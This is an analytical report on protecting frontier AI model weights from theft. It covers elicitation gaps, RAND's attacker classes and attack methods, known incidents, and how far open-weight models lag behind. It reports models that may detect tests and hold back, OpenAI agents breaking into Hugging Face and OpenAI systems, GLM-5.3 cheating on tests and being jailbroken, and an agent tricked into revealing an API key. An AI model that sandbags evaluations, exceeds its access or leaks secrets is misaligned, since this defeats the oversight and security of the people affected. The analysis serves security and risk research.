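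For biology, they trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialist questions, including some on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 model on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest, and the two scored about the same on a set of outside tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

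For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 competition puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test, but the scores barely changed. In simulated networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it got hints. They also tried other ways of training and sampling, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but anyone making them on a live system would be easy to notice.

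OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field. This is about the best public measurement of the elicitation gap in August 2025. The testers had better training methods than most thieves would, and they spent about as much as a serious attacker. Wallace and colleagues still say they may have fallen short because they used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try to restore the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

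The exercise is less helpful for estimating a crossing time. OpenAI reported that the model was below the threshold but did not estimate how far below, so *B* has no value. In biology the distance may have been small, because the model was close to o3, and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. In hacking, most failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, persisting with promising approaches and using tools. AISI later found that leading models had become much better at sustained work of this kind. A forecast would depend on whether further training could bring the gpt-oss weights to the same level, which nobody has shown.

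### Stating the attacker's resources and time

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker reflects a newer way to set the standard for a test. Goemans and colleagues call a model's absolute capability ceiling "an increasingly elusive target", because finding it could take endless computing and software experiments. They report that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Evaluators can at least try to answer that question, and others can check whether the resources and time assumed were realistic.

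Anthropic has written versions of this into its thresholds. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2024 policy, whose threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons assumed attackers with funding, up to a year to spend and no initial expertise. Anthropic would compare what they could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The July 2026 policy adds a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Here Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it would let that team do without a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps only hundreds.

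An attacker with a year to work also benefits from a year of other people's discoveries. If *g* = 4, a model needs a margin of at least 4x on the day of its test to stay below the threshold for that year, even if it is stolen that day. A tester who gives a simulated attacker a large budget but only today's methods accounts for the attacker's resources but leaves out most of the effect of the extra time.

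That omission seems to be common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 25% on how its capability assessments account for post-training enhancements. The developer had promised to test with the tools and scaffolds "in the current ecosystem" that a particular attacker might use. The reviewers praised it for also mentioning that automated AI research might produce unexpected enhancements, but wanted more detail on how it would allow for them.

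The one-year period is also arbitrary, because a thief can keep the model for longer. A model might stay below the threshold for twelve months when assessed against the stated attacker, then cross it in month fourteen while the same attacker still has it.

### Why forecasts of later gains are weak

The crossing time depends heavily on *g*, especially when *g* is small. A 6x buffer lasts nine months if *g* = 10 and nearly ten years if *g* = 1.2. Current evidence doesn't settle which value is closer for a particular danger. Newer models tend to gain more from extra computing, so a value of *g* based on 2023 models could be too low for a model stolen in 2026.

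Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for gains from extra computing at run time, where researchers have begun to find regular relationships between the amount of computing and performance. They consider gains from new tools and scaffolds harder to extrapolate, although researchers can measure past ones, and gains from restricted assets harder still. They conclude that safety decisions can't yet rely much on forecasts, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind are both investing in forecasting.

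The formula also assumes steady progress, but progress comes in jumps. A single step like reasoning training, with its roughly tenfold gain, would take a stolen model past a 6x buffer as soon as the thief had the resources to apply it, even though a forecast based on the previous year might have shown almost no progress. Progress can also slow down. If all the enhancements that will ever exist for a set of weights together provide a gain of less than *B*, the model never crosses the threshold, and any finite crossing time is too pessimistic.

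The threshold is also uncertain because developers describe dangerous capability in words, such as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make a weapon. Nobody knows how much effective compute that corresponds to, and Anthropic said only that it had "aimed" for a 6x buffer. A developer can estimate how quickly its test scores are rising and still be badly wrong about the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

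The calculation can still be useful despite these weaknesses, because a developer that publishes a range for *g* and a guess at its elicitation gap lets others dispute its assumptions. A developer makes such assumptions even if it doesn't publish them. Protecting a model according to today's score alone amounts to assuming that *g* = 1, which the evidence contradicts for at least some tasks. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for internal forecasts before each training run, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level, but Anthropic treated them as information for its managers and didn't commit to acting on them.

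### Models that recognise a test

These estimates assume that a model performs as well as it can when tested. In 2023, Anthropic worried that a future model with its own goals might be aware enough to hide its abilities under some testing conditions. By July 2026, Anthropic was describing AI as a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and gave this as one reason it could not guarantee its safety case against sabotage by AI systems.

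A model that holds back on tests widens the elicitation gap. This is worse than a gap caused by a small budget or a poor scaffold, which should narrow as testing methods improve. If the model recognises each new test and holds back every time, the developer gets reassuring results that all share the same error. A 3x error of this kind cuts the 15.5 months in the table to 6, however often the developer repeats the test. The model may not hold back for the thief, because real work might not resemble a test.

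Testers might be able to use fine-tuning to expose an ability that a model is hiding. In experiments by Che and colleagues, 16 training steps brought back knowledge that prompting had failed to reveal. But researchers had suppressed that knowledge in a small model that wasn't trying to conceal anything. It would be risky to assume that such brief training would work as well on a much more capable model that was hiding an ability on purpose.

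## Who could steal model weights, and what is known of attempts

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American think tank RAND, sorts possible thieves into five classes and estimates what each could do. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and information-security specialists from government.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls these classes operational capacities, or OCs, and defines each by the people, time and money that go into a single operation.

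| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
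| OC4 | 100, with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND thinks the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer's risk of an OC5 attack therefore depends on how badly a state wants its model, which can change after the developer has chosen its security measures.

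The budgets can be misleading when the attacker is a state. A state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them, so it can run another operation for much less money than a newcomer would need.

RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, though the measures differ. They are an odd fit, since a disgruntled researcher may have no money or hacking skill. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a scenario in which an employee uses a company's own AI to hand the weights to a foreign government.

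Other researchers have used the scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses OC1 to OC3 attackers to model crimes such as phishing and ransomware. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work from weights to research secrets and keeps the definitions unchanged.

### Nine ways in

RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories and estimated the chance that a single operation from each class would succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table shows the highest score in each category.

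| Category | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code by exploiting software flaws | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stealing or guessing login details | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the access control system itself | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Getting around the main security system, for example through a less protected copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
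| Reaching isolated networks or intercepting data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting physical access to equipment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising suppliers and their products | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Recruiting, bribing or extorting people | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

An amateur has no method of stealing model weights with more than a 60% chance of success. A lone professional has two such methods, a criminal syndicate or insider has 13, a standard state operation has 18, and a top-priority state operation has 29. A company that completely closes off one category of attack can still be vulnerable to the others.

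These odds are for one step of a theft against an average technology company with only basic security. A leading AI developer should be harder to attack, and a thief usually needs several steps. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, it succeeds about 34% of the time. But repeated attempts raise the chance that the weights are stolen. If each operation had a 5% chance of getting them, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeded.

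The scores for OC4 and OC5 are less reliable than the rest. The experts agreed fairly well about criminals and amateurs but much less about states, especially on exotic methods such as reading stray signals from equipment. RAND warns that its list may understate the threat, because states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about. RAND also assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government were willing to raid it.

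### What a thief does with the copy

A state that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft quiet, because the developer would tighten its security if it found out, and the state may want to steal the next model too. The state can pay specialists to improve the copy and combine it with restricted data. It could also use the model to speed up its own AI research or to break into other networks, perhaps including the developer's.

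*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals a powerful American model. It notes that the weights could let the thief use the full model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, which would help a rival build its next model.

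Stealing one current American model would more likely save China months than years. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that theft could wipe out years of technological advantage, which seems too high, at least for China.

A criminal group has to turn stolen weights into money. It can sell them many times, but each buyer can resell them too, so the price should fall as copies spread. It can also try to extort the developer. The developer would be paying for a promise that the group won't sell or publish the weights, and couldn't check whether the group had deleted them. Refusing is often sensible, and thezvi, in issue *AI #192* of an AI newsletter, praised the company GMO for turning down a huge ransom demand. But a gang that isn't paid has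 less reason to keep the weights secret and might publish them to frighten its next victim.

### The hardware a thief needs

To run a stolen model, a thief needs its architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) and enough computing power. RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

Leading models take up terabytes of storage. For example, a model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 chips, which would need fast connections between them. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to seven chips, probably with some loss of quality. Running the model also requires memory beyond what the weights take up.

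*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the cost of a dedicated cluster for fine-tuning open-weight models between $50,000 and $1 million. It puts the cost of the September 11 attacks in the same range, at about $900,000 in today's money. An attacker with an OC2 budget couldn't afford such a cluster, but a criminal syndicate might be able to, and a state easily could.

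Renting chips costs much less than buying them. In 2024 RAND estimated the computing cost of running a model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that rate, the largest budget in AISI's April 2026 hacking tests, 100 million tokens, would cost less than $500. A thief with a few rented chips would probably pay more, because large providers run their hardware more efficiently.

A lack of hardware mostly limits how many copies a thief can run at once. One running copy may be enough to attack a single company, but a state that wants thousands of copies doing AI research needs data centres. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so even China couldn't use a stolen model on the scale its American developer could.

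Some criminals avoid the cost of running a model by hijacking other people's systems. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people looking for models to use or trying stolen API keys. But these criminals wanted models that were already running, and few exposed servers have enough linked chips to run a stolen frontier model.

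### How a copy changes hands

Passing on the weights is much easier than stealing them. Two terabytes of weights fit on an ordinary portable drive, or take about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. The recipient doesn't need the thief's skills, so people other than states may end up with a model that only a state could have stolen.

A state that steals a model may fail to keep its copy secret. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches, and cites WikiLeaks' 2017 claim to have obtained a trove of the CIA's hacking tools. A stolen model would probably be useful to more people than those tools were.

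### What attackers have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the incidents below that have come to light since then involved weight theft.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders, so nobody had to break into their systems. A developer that shares weights with partners relies on their security and honesty as well as its own.

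RAND reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft in 2022, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a separate infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Source code and emails can show an attacker where a company keeps its weights and who has access to them.

Attackers more often steal access to models than the weights themselves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole one of its API keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. A researcher had put an AI-written web application online, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check. The attacker asked an AI agent in the application to reveal the key, then used it for three weeks. METR runs so many large experiments that nobody recognised the extra traffic as theft.

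In May, hackers who seemed to be after money systematically probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, phished staff and made heavy use of AI agents to search for flaws. METR believes they got no private data, but a bug was exposing some sensitive model outputs at the time, and the attackers had tested that part of the system in passing. An independent researcher later found the bug.

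The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The alleged targets were conversations and travel plans, and the case has not gone to trial. Someone who can bug an executive conference room is already past many of the defences that would stop an outsider.

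Five people familiar with OpenAI told the newspaper that staff had warned for years that lax controls would let outsiders, including foreign governments, get sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show this protection is working.

In July 2026, the intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), they ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and got into OpenAI's systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. RAND's five classes describe groups of people, so they don't cover this case well. An AI agent working inside a company has something like an insider's access and can search for flaws much faster than an employee.

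In *AI #192*, thezvi reports that security testers also reached Anthropic's internal Slack messages, through flaws in other companies' products. RAND estimated that a criminal syndicate would have a better than 60% chance of carrying out this kind of supplier attack against an average company.

American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of copying AI models from the models' outputs, which doesn't require taking the weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

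### What the lack of a confirmed theft can show

This record is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would have become public. Suppose that, before seeing the record, someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 30%, and gives the same chance for a criminal group. Suppose also that the public would learn of 20% of state thefts and 80% of criminal ones. If no theft has become public, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of a state theft only to about 26%, but lowers the chance of a criminal theft to about 8%.

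Those numbers are invented, but the difference between states and criminals is realistic. When a criminal sells or leaks a model, or demands a ransom for it, other people learn of the theft. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

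Detection can also depend on luck. METR missed the heavy use of its stolen key for three weeks, and it learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it in May. Weights should be easier to protect in this respect than a key, because RAND expects the size of the files to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor. But this only helps if the developer monitors the places where copies exist, including the less protected ones.

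State thefts sometimes become public. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk, gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone, and China still stole many of the plans. So 20% may be too low for state thefts. States may also have made few serious attempts, since they have had other ways to catch up. Still, the record is decent evidence that criminals haven't been trading stolen frontier models, and weak evidence about whether a state has one.

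### The same attackers a year later

RAND defines its classes of attacker by their people, time and money, so a group can become much more capable without changing class. Its scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and it flagged several methods as likely to change very rapidly, including tricking staff, cracking passwords and every attack specific to AI.

AI models have quickly become better at hacking in AISI's tests. Older models soon stopped making progress, however long they ran, but in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when the tests stopped. A criminal group with access to a comparable model could therefore get further than it could a year earlier with the same staff, by paying to run the model for longer. The tests were simulations, and Anthropic controls who can use Mythos. But thezvi reports in *AI #193* that GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download,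 was able to compromise the Firefox browser.

Criminals are already automating parts of their work. The attack tool that Symantec caught had instructions to run for up to 100,000 steps, looking for new targets, breaking in and stealing passwords without asking a human for approval. Symantec's researchers recognised each technique, but thought combining them in one agent would let less skilled people run large campaigns.

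Unreported software flaws could make the biggest difference to who can steal weights. In 2024, RAND scored a lone professional at 2 and a criminal syndicate at 4 for finding and using such a flaw. It gave $500,000 as an example estimate of the cost of buying or developing an attack that runs code through the Chrome browser, which is 50 times an OC2 budget. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #190* that a group had used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days and claimed a $250,000 reward for it. The group may have been experts, so this doesn't prove that a lone criminal could do the same, but it suggests that a lone criminal is closer to being able to than RAND's scores implied.

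Improvements at each step also compound. If a theft takes three independent steps and better tools raise the chance of success at each from 30% to 70%, the chance of completing the theft rises from under 3% to about 34%. A developer whose security was good enough against a group in 2025 could face a serious threat from the same group in 2026, even if the group had hired nobody and the developer's defences worked as before.

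Defenders can use the same tools. The Chrome attack earned a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw so that engineers can fix it, and METR used AI agents to help investigate its own breach. But a fix protects the weights only after the developer installs it.

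## Whether a stolen model still matters once newer and open models exist

While a stolen model improves, AI companies keep training better ones, and some developers post theirs for anyone to download. By the time new methods make the stolen model dangerous, an equally dangerous one may be available for free. The theft's marginal harm, meaning the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway, would then be small, and a developer that had paid for strong security to prevent the theft would have wasted much of the money. This is a serious objection to the five-step scenario, and it is correct for some combinations of numbers.

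### The harmful window

A stolen copy adds danger during the harmful window, which runs from the day the copy crosses the threshold to the day an open-weight model crosses it too. When the window ends depends on how fast the best models improve and on the open-weight lag, which is how long open models take to match them.

If the best model in the world is 6x below the danger threshold on the day it is tested, and the effective compute of the best models grows 15x a year, the frontier crosses the threshold after ln 6 / ln 15 years, or about 8 months. Open models, with a lag of 4 months, cross it at about 12 months. If later methods improve a stolen copy of the tested model by 4x a year, the copy crosses after 15.5 months, more than three months after open models do, so there is no window in which the copy is dangerous and open models are not. At 10x a year, the copy crosses after just over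 9 months, and the window lasts 2.6 months.

With *F* for the frontier's yearly growth and *L* for the lag in years, the length of the window is:

*W* = *L* − ln *B* × (1 / ln *g* − 1 / ln *F*)

If *W* is negative, there is no window. *F* should be larger than *g*, because new models benefit from better training and more computing power as well as from most of the methods that improve old ones. The stolen copy therefore falls behind the frontier after starting level with it, and the window can't be longer than the lag. The window shrinks as the buffer *B* grows, because the copy has more time to fall behind before it becomes dangerous, so the objection is strongest for models that passed their tests by a wide margin. For a model only 1.5x below the threshold, the window is 2.3 months at *g* = 4 and 3.7 months at *g* = 10.

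Of these inputs, only the lag was measured directly. The 6x buffer was Anthropic's target in 2023, and the values of *g* and *F* are assumptions. If MIRI's estimate of 16x to 60x a year from better methods alone is right, 15x is too low for the frontier, since companies also keep buying more chips. With *F* = 60, open models would cross at about the same time as the copy that gains 10x a year, so even that window would close. But *g* would probably be higher too if methods were improving that fast.

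### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind the best models of any kind, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months. It is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the older model.

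A general index may not reflect dangerous skills, so hacking tests are more useful here. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI tested them on 70 short tasks and on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier in the network. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse in the network. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's hacking index to estimate how far behind GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was.

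*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest general figures. It counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with a given score and the release of an open model that matches it.

| Source | What it measures | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
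| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General capability | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |

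A model's lag is shortest at its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, when it was still the best open model.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder at raising the public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of that may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly. If the true lag is 8 months, open models in the example cross at about 16 months, and even the copy that gains only 4x a year does so two weeks earlier. AISI's figures may slightly overstate the lag, because the institute made no special effort to get the most out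 of the open models.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did significantly worse than the latest closed models.

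### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

When AISI published its figures, it cautioned that they didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made in April 2026. Anthropic had given access only to selected defenders, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything similar. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that models with similar abilities had arrived. According to Realtid's Swedish news report *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, Anthropic's comparison found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

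So a criminal who had stolen Mythos Preview in April would have had about five months with a capability that nobody could download. After that, the stolen copy would have been worth much less. GLM-5.3's refusals would have been little obstacle, since Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

By then, the best closed models had advanced further. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but Realtid adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon twelve of twelve, in tests that were not identical. This difference would matter to a thief deciding what to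 steal next, though it doesn't affect the window for an older copy, which depends on when open models reach a fixed level of danger.

GLM-5.3, released in August, is also evidence about *g*. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that, according to Zhipu, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and gained its hacking ability from longer training in more varied task environments. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from software flaws. These are the company's own claims, and the added training may have been expensive. But if they are right, a fixed base model gained considerable dangerous skill within a few months, and a well-equipped thief might achieve the same with stolen weights. The case supports the objection by showing how quickly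 open models catch up, but it also suggests that *g* for hacking could be well above 4, which weakens the objection.

### How much harm fits into a few months

A stolen model can do harm even if newer or open models soon match it. Defenders in Anthropic's programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief with the same model could have searched for the same flaws at the same time and exploited them before they were fixed. Fixes also take time to reach users after they are published. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

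Someone who needs a year of laboratory work to build a biological weapon after getting help from a model won't finish within a three-month window. But the theft would let that person start three months earlier, so the added harm is an earlier attack, plus any chance that a new vaccine or an arrest would have prevented the later one.

An open release also gives the capability to defenders. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that made this argument for open weights. For example, CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on closed models had blocked the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the letter and thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Either way, a theft gives the model only to the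 thief, so a stolen model could do more harm than the record of an open model with the same test scores would suggest.

### What can reopen the window

The example assumes that testers judged every model equally well, that companies release their models promptly, and that open models are as good at the dangerous task as at everything else. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time. Figures are in months, and the sizes of the changes are illustrative.

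| Change to the example | Open models cross | Window if *g* = 4 | Window if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | None | 2.6 |
| Tests missed 3x in every model | 7.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Tests missed 3x in the stolen model only | 11.9 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Companies keep new models private for 3 months | 14.9 | None | 5.6 |
| Open models gain the dangerous skill 12 months late | 23.9 | 8.4 | 14.6 |

An undetected elicitation gap matters most if it affects only the stolen model. If poor test methods cause the gap, open models are probably also more dangerous than they look, and both crossing dates move earlier. The window opens, but only by about a month at the slower rate. A model that deliberately holds back on tests, or has an unusual skill that nobody tested for, is further ahead of the open models than its developer thinks, so its window can be longer than the measured lag.

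#### Models that companies don't release

Every published lag is measured from a public release or from public test scores. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a thief who steals it during that time is three months further ahead of the open models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag, because rivals who can't use the model can't train on its outputs.

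One recent test suggests that a restricted model's advantage can be modest. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of *WIRED* reporting, the evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder network, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, while each OpenAI attempt cost $17 to $46, so an attacker who didn't need the last few objectives would have had little reason to steal the restricted model.

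The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but Epoch AI's data lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. If the leading open developers all stopped publishing weights, a stolen model could remain more capable than any downloadable model for years.

#### Open models without the dangerous knowledge

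Developers can filter dangerous material out of an open model's training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, in one case with filtering that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Filtering out an entire scientific field seems to withstand tampering better than filtering out a narrow topic. But the filtering that OpenAI's researchers tried for gpt-oss was ineffective.

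If open developers filtered well, their models could match the frontier on general tests and still be far behind in biology. A developer that assumed the general four-month lag also applied to biology would then badly underestimate the window. Such a gap seems less likely in hacking, because the knowledge that helps attackers is closely tied to what defenders and ordinary programmers need. Filtering extends the window only if every capable open developer does it, since one unfiltered model is enough to end it. Training an open model to refuse doesn't extend the window, because users can remove the refusals.

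#### A thief with private data or methods

A government with private data or training methods might improve a stolen model far more than public methods would. But it could use the same resources on an open model, so the fair comparison is between the two improved models. If a private method is worth 3x on any model, the result is the same as in the second row of the table, with a window of 1.1 or 3.5 months. If the method is worth 6x, the stolen copy is dangerous at once, while the government would otherwise have had to wait four months for a good enough open model. The thief gains the full lag but no more, unless the method works much better on the stolen model, which is possible because stronger models have often benefited more from enhancement.

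#### Faster AI research

A stolen model can speed up a rival developer's AI research long before it could help anyone build a weapon, so a window based on a misuse threshold doesn't capture this harm. Suppose a stolen model doubles the speed of a rival's research for four months, until an equally good open model appears. The rival does eight months of work in four and keeps the extra progress after the stolen copy is obsolete. If the rival also steals the next model, it can keep working at the faster pace.

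This kind of theft can also give everyone a dangerous open model sooner, if the rival publishes the weights of its next model. The calculation treats the date when dangerous open models arrive as fixed, so it would count the early release as a reason the theft did little harm, even though the theft caused it.

### Whether a developer may count other companies' models

A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for less protection if dangerous information became more widely available, but not if it spread through other companies' language models. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and reasoned that the danger of other companies' models didn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

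The rule is in some tension with the rest of the policy, which defines a catastrophic risk as large-scale damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. If an attacker could have done the same damage with a freely downloadable model, the theft of Anthropic's model made no difference by this definition. The footnote bars the company from making this argument even when it is true.

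If two companies have equally dangerous models and weak security, each can correctly say that better security would achieve nothing, because a thief would rob the other one. Both then leave their models exposed, although no thief would have had a dangerous model if both had protected them. A safety policy is supposed to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer followed it, and a policy that lets each company justify its weak security by the weak security of others can't do that. Companies also have a financial interest in concluding that their rivals' models are just as dangerous, and the comparisons are uncertain enough to let them.

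The argument is weaker for a model whose weights are already public. The second company in the example could still improve its security, but nobody can take back an open release. Strong security costs money and slows research. Spending heavily to keep a capability from people who already have it leaves less for measures that would help, such as fixing software or preparing for an outbreak.

It seems reasonable, then, to count an open model that already exists if testers have examined it on the same dangerous task with as much effort as they put into the closed one. A rival's poorly guarded closed model shouldn't count, because its developer can still protect it. An expected open model is a harder case. GLM-5.3 arrived within months of Mythos Preview, but a developer relying on this in April would have been guessing, and a wrong guess would have left a dangerous model badly protected. Even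 an existing open model offsets only the dangers it shares with the stolen one, and a match on hacking tests is no evidence of a match in biology or AI research.

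## What each security level requires and how long it takes to build

A developer protecting a model has to decide which thieves to stop. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. For each attack method on its list, RAND picked out the weakest class that it judged to have more than a 20% chance of success, and put the defence against that method in that class's level. It then adjusted the levels after talking with experts. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

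| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds to protect the weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
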